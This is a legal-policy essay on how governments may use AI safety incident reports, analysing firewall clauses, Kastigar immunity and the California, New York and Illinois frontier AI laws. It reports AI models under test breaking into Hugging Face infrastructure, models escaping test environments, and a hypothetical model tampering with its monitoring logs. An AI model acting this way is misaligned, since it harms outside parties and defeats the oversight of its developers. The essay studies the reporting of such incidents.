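# Legal limits on how governments may use AI safety reports

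## What these clauses do and why they are proposed

A growing number of laws require developers of advanced AI models to report serious incidents to a government, and sometimes to submit their own risk assessments. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. Much of the reported information is confidential, and officials could use it for purposes that have little to do with safety. Some laws and bills therefore contain a use limitation, a rule that a government may use the information only for stated purposes, or may not use it for certain others.

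A recent incident shows what such a report might contain. In July 2026, AI models under internal testing at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that its models were responsible. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI also informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act.

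A government holding a report like that could do at least six things with it. Security officials could respond to the danger, for instance by warning other companies. Legislators and regulators could write rules. A regulator or attorney general could fine or sue the developer. The receiving agency (the public body to which the report must go) could pass it to police or intelligence services, who may care as much about what the model can do as about what the developer did. A ministry could bring it up in a contract negotiation, or a politician could bring it up in a quarrel with the company. Someone could also leak the report.

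Several of these followed the July incident within weeks. On 23 July, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that names the breach as an example (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). In early August, a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records (Knowles, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 2026). The coalition also told OpenAI to stop the tests in question until it could run them safely, and on 24 August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The EU opened an investigation too (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

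All of these officials could work from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. So the episode is not evidence that anyone used a confidential report for a second purpose, and a limit on how Brussels may use OpenAI's report would not have hindered Alabama. The episode does give a fair idea of how many officials want this kind of information and how much their reasons differ.

### Five designs

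Legislators who want to restrict later uses have five main designs available, and they can combine them.

A limited-purpose clause lists what the government may do with a report and prohibits all other uses. If a statute permits only incident response and the writing of safety rules, an official who raises the report in a contract negotiation breaks the law, even if the drafters never considered that use. The list has to be narrow, because a purpose as broad as "public safety" would allow almost any use.

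A bar on enforcement use, or firewall clause, lets officials use the report for anything except punishing whoever submitted it. The clause may keep the report from staff who regulate, sue or prosecute, or it may let them read the report but forbid them to rely on it. Outsiders will find the second version much harder to check. Under either version, a regulator that learns the same facts from a whistleblower can still fine the company. A safe harbor, by contrast, protects the company from penalties for the reported conduct itself.

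Minimal content, or data minimization, means asking only for the information needed for the stated purpose. California's law, for example, requires only four items in an incident report: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description.

With anonymized or aggregated publication, the government releases totals or summaries that name no company. This helps less in AI than it would in a field where thousands of companies report, because only a few build the most advanced models. Any summary of the July 2026 breach, however carefully anonymized, would have pointed to OpenAI.

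Retention limits require the agency to delete a report after a set time or once it has served its purpose. They matter most for preventing uses that nobody can foresee when the report is filed, such as those by a later administration with different priorities.

| Design | Uses it would stop | Uses it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limited purposes (here, incident response and rule-writing) | Lawsuits and fines; transfer to police or intelligence agencies for their own ends; procurement and political disputes | Incident response; rule-writing; leaks by people willing to break the rule |
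| Bar on enforcement use | Lawsuits and fines; prosecution, if the bar extends to police and prosecutors | Incident response; rule-writing; intelligence use; procurement and political disputes; leaks |
| Minimal content | None outright, though all become harder | All six, with less to work from |
| Anonymized or aggregated publication | Official publication of the developer's name | Everything officials do with the original report |
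| Retention limits | Any use after deletion, including later leaks | All six before deletion |

Leaks are hard to address because a person who leaks a document has already decided to ignore the rules on it. The only ways to reduce the damage are to put as little as possible in the reports and to delete them, and both also take information away from the officials trying to respond to the danger.

### Secrecy is not a limit on use

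Confidentiality restricts who may see a report, and a use limitation restricts what its readers may do with it. A law can provide either one without the other, though drafters and commentators often treat them together.

A statute that only exempts safety reports from freedom-of-information law protects developers by keeping the reports from journalists and competitors, but it does not limit how the government uses them. The agency that receives a report is still free to send it to a prosecutor, brief the officials who buy software for the government, or open its own investigation.

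An evidentiary privilege is a rule that nobody may demand a document or use it as evidence in legal proceedings. It goes further because it can bind private plaintiffs as well as public ones. But a regulator may still read a privileged report and use it to decide whom to inspect next.

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, offers a milder protection. Under the code, filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Bastians and Herbosch point out. This provision does not restrict what the AI Office does after reading the report. The office can require corrective measures, request a model's withdrawal from the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

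### Direct and derivative use

Even an explicit ban on using a report leaves open what counts as use. Suppose a report records that a model got past its controls on a certain night. A prosecutor who puts the report before a jury uses it directly. Another prosecutor reads it, subpoenas the server logs for that night, interviews the engineers on duty, and builds a complete case without mentioning the report. Using a report as a lead to other evidence in this way is called derivative use. A clause that forbids only direct use creates some extra work for a competent prosecutor but little other difficulty.

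American courts have addressed this problem in cases about reluctant witnesses. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court held 5–2 that the government may compel the testimony anyway if it grants immunity from use of the testimony and any evidence derived from it. The government does not have to grant the broader "transactional" immunity, which would prevent it from prosecuting the witness over the matter at all. The immunity in *Kastigar* resembles a firewall clause that extends to derivative use, while transactional immunity resembles a safe harbor.

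The rule is strong because the government bears the burden of proof. If it later prosecutes the witness, it must show affirmatively that its evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the compelled testimony, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it. The Court restated this duty in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). The witness does not have to trace how investigators got from the testimony to the evidence, which would usually be impossible for someone outside the investigation.

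Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kastigar v. United States*, thought even this protection too weak. He argued that the government could meet its burden by mere assertion if the witness had no contrary evidence. An investigative apparatus may also have hundreds of employees, and even a prosecutor acting in good faith cannot be certain that none of them made forbidden use of the testimony. The same worry applies to a safety report that has passed through three or four agencies before a case begins.

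In the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face published its own account first, so any prosecutor had an independent source for the fact of the intrusion. But OpenAI identified its models as the cause. If OpenAI had told only a government, under a clause modeled on *Kastigar*, a prosecutor would have needed to prove that investigators traced the intrusion to OpenAI by some other route, perhaps through Hugging Face's server records.

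*Kastigar* gives AI developers no such protection. The Fifth Amendment privilege belongs to individuals, not corporations, and the *Kastigar* rule governs criminal prosecutions, while a developer may worry more about civil penalties. A legislature that wants the same protection for safety reports has to write it into the statute, including who must prove what.

### The arguments for limits

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal by academics, policy researchers and Google DeepMind staff. It proposes that developers report risk assessments, incidents and dangerous capabilities to governments, and share part of this information with one another and with independent experts. It also lists reasons a developer might hold back, since disclosure could reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage the company's reputation or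 expose it to lawsuits. A legal duty to disclose safety test results might even deter some developers from testing rigorously.

The argument from candor rests mainly on the company's control over what it investigates and how it writes up the results. A law can require a company to file a report, but it can't as easily make the company look hard for problems or describe them frankly. If officials can use a developer's own report to punish it, the developer is safest disclosing little. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that mostly voluntary reporting has a related problem, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

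It is hard to say how strong this effect is in AI. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office on an incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Fear of enforcement could explain the omission, but Bastians and Herbosch suggest it happened at least partly because the Act leaves unclear which incidents a developer must report. The EU's investigation can also be interpreted in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic, another large developer, had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Other developers might conclude that cooperation brings trouble, while a regulator might conclude that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps that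 only compulsion can fill.

The other argument for limits concerns the power of the state. A government can be a developer's regulator, customer and political opponent at the same time, and a file of the company's worst failures gives it leverage in each role. An official who merely mentions the file may get what he wants without making a decision that a court could review. Kolt and colleagues recognized that intended recipients might misuse reports, and they suggested that developers could disclose dangerous capabilities to some government bodies and not others. But they mainly proposed choosing secure, competent and independent agencies as recipients and giving developers a safe harbor from liability. They did not propose forbidding particular uses. Their list of possible American recipients included the Federal Trade Commission, which sues companies, and the National Security Council.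 With recipients like these, careful selection would not keep reports out of enforcement or intelligence work.

### The arguments against

Limits can shield companies that deserve to be sued. A developer that expects a lawsuit could put every damaging fact in a safety report and then argue that all later evidence derives from it. Under a burden like the one in *Kastigar*, the government would have to prove otherwise for each item, and some prosecutors would drop the case. Drafters can reduce this risk by protecting only the report and leaving the underlying logs, emails and witnesses open to investigation, but the government could then use the report to find that evidence. No wording can fully prevent both this derivative use and the shielding of companies that deserve to be sued.

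Arnold and Llerena raise a different objection, that information is worth only as much as the actions it leads to. Most of the cost of a report has been incurred once the developer has written it, and the public gets almost nothing for it if the report then sits in a state agency with little authority. They want reports to reach governors, legislatures and, where national security is at stake, the federal government. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models. But they also favor confidentiality and would let companies anonymize and aggregate some reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem.

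Their objection applies to limits on who may receive a report, but much less to limits on what recipients may do with it. A law could have the report sent to every agency able to act on it and bar them all from using it to impose penalties. This is harder when one body must both protect the public and punish offenders, as the AI Office must. If a broad firewall clause treated an order to withdraw a model as enforcement, the office's staff could learn from a protected report that a model was dangerous and have no power to act. A workable clause has to distinguish protective orders from penalties.

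Bastians and Herbosch propose a softer alternative. The AI Office could announce that it will presume good faith in companies that report all their incidents, and will concentrate on monitoring them instead of sanctioning them. The office would keep all its powers, but developers would be relying on a promise that it could withdraw.

### What to ask of a clause

A clause may protect only the mandatory report, or it may also protect attachments, answers to follow-up questions and evidence that officials find by following leads. A clause limited to mandatory filings would not cover the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office. Exceptions for crime, national security or public safety may also allow the uses that worried developers in the first place.

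How well a clause protects a developer also depends on who can enforce it. If only the government can, the developer must rely on the body that broke the rule to correct the breach. A right to object in court protects a developer better, but how much better depends on the remedy. Excluding a report from evidence can protect a defendant at trial, but it does not help a company that has lost a contract or seen its report published in a newspaper. Damages or penalties for the official responsible might help in those cases.

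Finally, the protections differ in how easily the government can remove them. An agency can rewrite its own guidance with little formal process. Changing a statute takes longer, but a legislature can repeal it after developers have filed their reports. Officials may then use the reports they hold, unless the repeal exempts old reports or the agency has deleted them. The rule in *Kastigar* is harder to remove than either because it rests on the Constitution, so Congress cannot repeal it by ordinary legislation.

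## California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It uses two of the five designs for limiting what officials can do with safety reports. Developers have to submit very little about an incident, and the state publishes incident data only as anonymized totals. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which has no closed list of permitted purposes, no bar on using a report in enforcement and no duty on the state to delete anything. The text also sets no conditions on the agencies and politicians to whom the state may pass a report.

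### Origins

Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. In 2024 he convened a group of AI researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report presented incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release and to update existing regulatory and enforcement powers. On that view, a regulator who learns of a problem from an incident report should act on it, which leaves little room for a firewall clause. The Legislature repeated the point about monitoring in SB 53's findings.

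State Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, in July 2025 to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That month a California Assembly committee added a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats and an anonymized annual report. The bill still sent incident reports to the attorney general, who would also have sued developers for penalties.

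Later amendments moved the reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a version-by-version record of the bill, also shows that legislators dropped a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030 and added regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The final text lets the Office of Emergency Services send the reports back to the prosecutor's office, so moving them did not create a firewall, though it may look like the start of one.

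### What developers must report

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also submit internal-use summaries, and only they face penalties.

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

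- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The act defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
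- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are high. California officials said the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 did not meet them, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research organization.

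When an incident qualifies, the developer has to supply only the four items listed earlier, the longest of which is a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so half a page would be enough. The developer doesn't have to attach logs, name the engineers involved or explain the cause. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. Such a report would often contain little that an official could use for another purpose.

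One of the four items, the reason the incident qualifies, could still seriously damage a developer. The developer may have to write that it lost control of a model and that somebody died as a result, which is close to what a plaintiff would need to prove. SB 53 has no provision like the one in the EU's Code of Practice that says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The developer normally has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, which may well be a police force. The four-item list governs the form that the Office of Emergency Services provides, and the public-records exemption covers incident reports submitted to that office. Neither provision covers a warning sent directly to a police department, though other laws may protect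 it. SB 53 therefore protects these urgent warnings less than ordinary incident reports, even though some of them go to criminal investigators.

The act leaves most of the design of the reporting channel to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must accept incident reports from members of the public as well as developers, and provide a confidential channel for the internal-use summaries. But the act does not specify how many employees may read an ordinary incident report, whether the office must log the copies it makes, or how long it keeps them. The office also does not have to publish its procedures on these points.

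### Where the reports can go next

The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies." Either may also send them reports from covered employees, the staff at AI companies who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The act protects these employees from retaliation when they report dangers or violations to the attorney general.

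Officials who transmit a report must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they may send it whatever they conclude. They do not have to record their reasons, notify the developer or obtain any promise from the recipient. The listed risks also concern leaks more than how an authorized recipient might use the information. An official could satisfy the requirement by sending a report over an encrypted connection to an agency that wants to punish the developer.

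Employees also have some reason to worry about this list. When publishing annual totals of employee reports, the attorney general must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But employee confidentiality is not among the risks to consider before sending someone an individual employee's report, even though a full report is far more likely than a total to reveal who wrote it.

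The federal government is by far the broadest of the permitted recipients, and it has already used its buying power against a California developer. In March 2026 the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a contract dispute in which the company refused to let the department use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. A federal district judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in a separate case. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, Anthropic has asked the appeals court to rehear that case.

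That dispute concerned contract terms, not a safety report. But if California had held a report of a serious incident at Anthropic, SB 53 would have allowed the state to send it to the Department of Defense, and would not have barred the department from citing it as a reason for the exclusion.

A developer may eventually be able to report under federal rules instead. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting scheme that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow that scheme then meets the state's reporting duty by following it. The scheme need not involve sending anything to California, and any limits on how governments use the reports would have to come from federal law.

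Incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, internal-use reports and employee reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot use it to obtain them. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such secrecy, and the Legislature said that public disclosure could threaten safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention misuse by officials. The exemption has no force outside California, so if the state sends a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act governs that copy.

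### What the attorney general may do with a report

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own published safety framework. The enforcement section does not restrict the evidence the attorney general may use to prove a violation.

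Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test dangerous models only on machines cut off from the internet. A model under test gets online anyway, and its actions injure someone. The developer files a truthful report within 15 days. The attorney general, whose office is an "appropriate" state agency on any ordinary reading, obtains the report and uses it in court as evidence that the developer broke its framework. Nothing in SB 53 prevents this direct use, so the harder question of derivative use never arises.

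The penalties can even make it cheaper for a developer that has broken its framework not to report. Assume that each violation brings the maximum penalty of $1 million, and that a report always leads to a suit over the framework. A developer that reports then pays $1 million. One that doesn't report pays $2 million if the state finds out, for breaking its framework and for failing to report, and nothing if the state doesn't. On average, not reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. Neither sum matters much to a company with revenue above $500 million, which would probably worry more about its reputation and about lawsuits under other laws, which SB 53 expressly still allows.

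A complete firewall would make the reporting duty itself hard to enforce, because the attorney general has to read a report to show that it was late, incomplete or false. A narrower clause could let officials use reports to enforce that duty but not to seek other penalties. The attorney general could then not use the report against the developer in the example in a case over the framework, but could still prove that case with logs and witnesses.

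A developer might argue that the act already implies a limit on how the government may use incident reports. The Legislature found that incident reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous capabilities, and suing a developer that reports an incident arguably does none of these. I would not expect a court to accept this argument.

 The Legislature also listed accountability and competition among the benefits of transparency, and it told courts to construe the act liberally.

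SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the frameworks and transparency reports they publish, but its only retention rule requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. This works against developers because investigators know that a full version exists and who has it. The state has no duty to delete what it receives, so an incident report from 2026 could still be on file under a governor elected in 2034.

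### Internal-use summaries

The summaries of internal-use risk have somewhat stronger protection. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries can cover unreleased models unknown to outsiders. The office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know." The provision that allows reports to be sent to other bodies mentions incident reports and employee reports, but not these summaries.

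LawAI concludes that the act does not authorize the office to share them. This is the natural reading, since courts often infer that a statute permitting officials to share two kinds of document does not permit them to share a third. If it is right, the omission is the closest SB 53 comes to a firewall clause.

The need-to-know restriction would not prevent the attorney general from reading a summary, however. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to submit a compliant summary, and can hardly prove that a summary falls short without reading it. A lawyer preparing that case has a plausible need to know, because the act does not specify which purposes qualify. The attorney general could also use general investigative powers to demand the underlying assessment from the developer, which the restriction on the office's copy would not prevent.

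The Governor may also learn what a summary contains, since the agency is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Its director could describe the contents at a meeting without transmitting the document. Whether that would break the need-to-know rule depends on why the Governor needed the information, and an outsider would probably never hear about the conversation.

The two sets of rules also overlap. The need-to-know requirement applies to "any reports related to internal use," which seems broad enough to include an incident report about an internal model. Yet the office may send incident reports to the Legislature and the federal government. The act does not specify how the two provisions apply together.

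The omission could also prevent the office from sharing a summary when it has a good reason to. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen, the office might want a federal laboratory to examine the finding, but on LawAI's reading it would have no authority to send the summary. A limited-purpose clause would permit that transfer but forbid the office to use the summary in a contract negotiation, for example. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, because it restricts who receives a summary but leaves the office free to decide how to use it.

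### Anonymizing reports from five companies

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated," and with so few developers, the choice of method could determine whether readers can tell which developer an incident involved.

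Suppose there are five large developers, A to E, and three incidents in a year: one theft of weights, one loss of control and one deception by a model. The office publishes those three counts without naming the companies. But a newspaper had reported in March that one of Company A's models tampered with the logs its engineers used to monitor it. A reader who would otherwise have had a one-in-five chance of guessing which company reported the deception can now be nearly certain that it was Company A.

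The anonymized count also makes public Company A's confidential judgment of the episode, which the newspaper did not print. Deception counts as a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so Company A must have told the state that the episode did. The company may have been telling the press that the episode was minor.

Competitors can work out more. If each incident came from a different company and Company B knows that it reported the theft, B can attribute the deception to A. That leaves C, D and E as the possible sources of the loss-of-control report.

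The office could publish less, at a cost to its readers:

| What the office publishes | What a reader can infer about Company A | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| One theft, one loss of control, one deception | That A reported the deception and judged it to increase catastrophic risk | Causes and details |
| Three critical safety incidents | That A may have reported one of them | The types of incident, and any trend in them |
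| Fewer than five incidents | Almost nothing | Whether any incident happened at all |
| Totals by type, once there are at least ten incidents | Less, because A's incident is one among several | Timeliness: at three a year, the first figures take four years |

Merging the types can hide an important change. If all three incidents the next year were deceptions, the published total would again be three, and the public would not learn that deceptions had tripled. Suppressing small numbers is worse in an industry this small, because the office could publish "fewer than five" every year. Under either method, legislators would lose less information than the public, since the office may send them the original incident reports.

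The count may also be zero. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If none of them met SB 53's thresholds, an accurate annual report could give the impression that little happened that year.

### The case for collecting and sharing more

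LawAI argues that under SB 53 the state learns too little and shares what it learns too narrowly. In recommendations responding to a later executive order, it objects that three of the four incident categories apply only after harm has occurred, and that the fourth depends on a judgment about catastrophic risk that no developer can make with confidence. A developer might not have to report a foreign government's theft of its model's weights. The office cannot order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Because developers summarize only the internal-use assessments they choose to conduct, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

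LawAI proposes making several events reportable whether or not harm follows, including the theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and a model carrying out a cyberattack autonomously. Developers can observe these events, so they would have less room to argue that an incident did not qualify. The office could add categories by regulation. Developers would also have to report near misses, and the duty would cover all their foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach exceeded that threshold.

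The proposals on investigation go further and would let the office compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, require the developer to answer specific questions, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. They would also have to replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly reports on a wider range of risks, and provide an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level.

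LawAI also proposes letting the state share reports more widely. The state is currently not allowed to send incident reports to other developers exposed to the same failure, and it can only arguably send them to other states. Under the proposed amendments, the office could send both incident and risk reports to federal agencies and to agencies in other states, under "equivalent confidentiality protections." It could also send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability and publish anonymized findings soon after an incident as well as once a year.

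The confidentiality condition is the closest LawAI comes to a use restriction. It would prevent a federal agency from publishing a California report, but the agency could still use the report to investigate the developer or cancel its contract. The recommendations include no bar on enforcement use, no safe harbor and no deletion duty. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also from LawAI, urges prosecutors to test whether the federal anti-hacking statute applies when AI agents break into other companies' systems. LawAI also wants developers to report autonomous cyberattacks to California. Together, the two pieces would give a developer's lawyer good reason to keep such a report short.

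LawAI is right that four items are too few to explain why a model escaped. But SB 53 protects developers mostly by keeping the reports brief, and these amendments would remove that protection without replacing it. Legislators could add a use limitation without reducing what the state learns. The power to compel testimony makes such a limitation more important, because individual employees could invoke the Fifth Amendment and demand the immunity described in *Kastigar*, while their employer could not.

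### Executive Order N-9-26

Pressure to revise the act grew after the Hugging Face breach. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Wiener said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the breach, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

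Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The agency had to consider at least four ideas:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories to conduct periodic audits;
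- having such organizations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

All four would give the state more information or more control. The order did not ask the agency to consider how officials may use the information. It also did not itself change the definition of a reportable incident, which only the Legislature can change.

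Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's announcement, they include expanded incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The state would also be able to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of these headline proposals limits the use of reports. They remain recommendations, although Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

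The shutdown power would give developers much more to lose by reporting an incident. A large developer can absorb a $1 million penalty, but losing its main model for a month could cost far more, and its own incident report might prompt the shutdown order. The Legislature could add a firewall clause that lets officials use a report to stop a dangerous model but not to seek a fine later.

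## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws on California's SB 53, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither adds the limits that SB 53 lacks. Officials in both states may use a developer's safety reports to sue it, and neither law requires the state to delete them. The laws differ most in who receives the reports. In New York, reports go to an office inside the state's financial regulator, while in Illinois, incident reports go to an emergency agency and the attorney general.

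Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. According to a summary on Mondaq, that version would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. The amendment, bill S8828, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, copies California's four categories of critical safety incident and its four-item report.

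| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who else may receive them | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any governmental entity | Same list as California |
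| Who else may receive internal-use summaries | Nobody named | Any governmental entity | Nobody named |
| Who can sue over safety violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Limit on enforcement use | None | None | None |
| State's duty to delete | None | None | None |
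| First anonymized annual report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

### What New York changed

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. By the deadline, the developer may know that somebody died and that its model was involved, but not whether the model caused the death. The state's files will therefore contain early guesses. As in California, later amendments are optional, and the state has no duty to correct or remove a guess that turns out to be wrong.

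The RAISE Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The act does not protect an early admission that turns out to be accurate. Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. The final text omits this, but a developer can still describe those limits in its report.

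New York can share reports much more freely than California. The office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act doesn't define that phrase, which on an ordinary reading covers federal agencies, other states and city police. The act lists several factors for the office to consider, such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies, and most of them are reasons to share. The office "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sending a report but doesn't have to, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" them.

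The change to internal-use summaries matters more. LawAI reads California's act as giving the state no authority to share these summaries, but New York's act expressly allows it. New York also limits access to staff "authorized to know" the information, while California requires a "specific need to know." Since the office presumably decides whom to authorize, the New York rule restricts it very little.

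California and New York ask for summaries of the same kind of assessment, so a developer will probably file nearly identical documents in each. California's tighter rule then offers little protection, because a federal agency that can't get the summary from California can ask New York for it. A developer might avoid this by keeping an unreleased model entirely in California, since New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. But one engineer using the model from a Manhattan office could be enough to bring it under the act.

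Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A secure channel would make leaks less likely, but it would not by itself restrict how the receiving states used the reports. Most states have no frontier AI law that could do so.

New York would also receive reports that California might not. A developer that follows an approved federal scheme instead of New York's must still send the office a copy of every federal report at the same time. If Congress barred federal agencies from using such reports in enforcement, New York's attorney general could still use the state's copies unless the bar also applied to states.

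### An office inside a financial regulator

The Department of Financial Services regulates banks and insurers. Its new AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), can write rules to implement the act. DIGIT may also "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. A court would probably read this as a power to impose those requirements, because the sentence is in a section on rulemaking, though a developer could argue that considering a requirement is different from imposing one.

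DIGIT could therefore respond to a useless half-page incident report by adopting a rule that makes every developer explain the technical cause of its incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power. However, the RAISE Act's public-records exemption expressly covers only incident reports submitted under the reporting section and assessments of internal-use risk, and it cites the wrong section for the assessments. A court would probably overlook that error, but it might not extend the exemption to answers that developers give under a later rule. Developers would then have to rely on the state's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

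DIGIT also collects information about who owns the developers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or owned that much at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need name only owners of 50 percent or more. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office," which could allow the office to ask further questions. The act doesn't limit what officials may do with the list of owners, and the list isn't covered by the act's special records exemption.

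The large developers pay the office's running costs in pro rata shares. If a developer fails to file a statement or files a false one, DIGIT may hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day.

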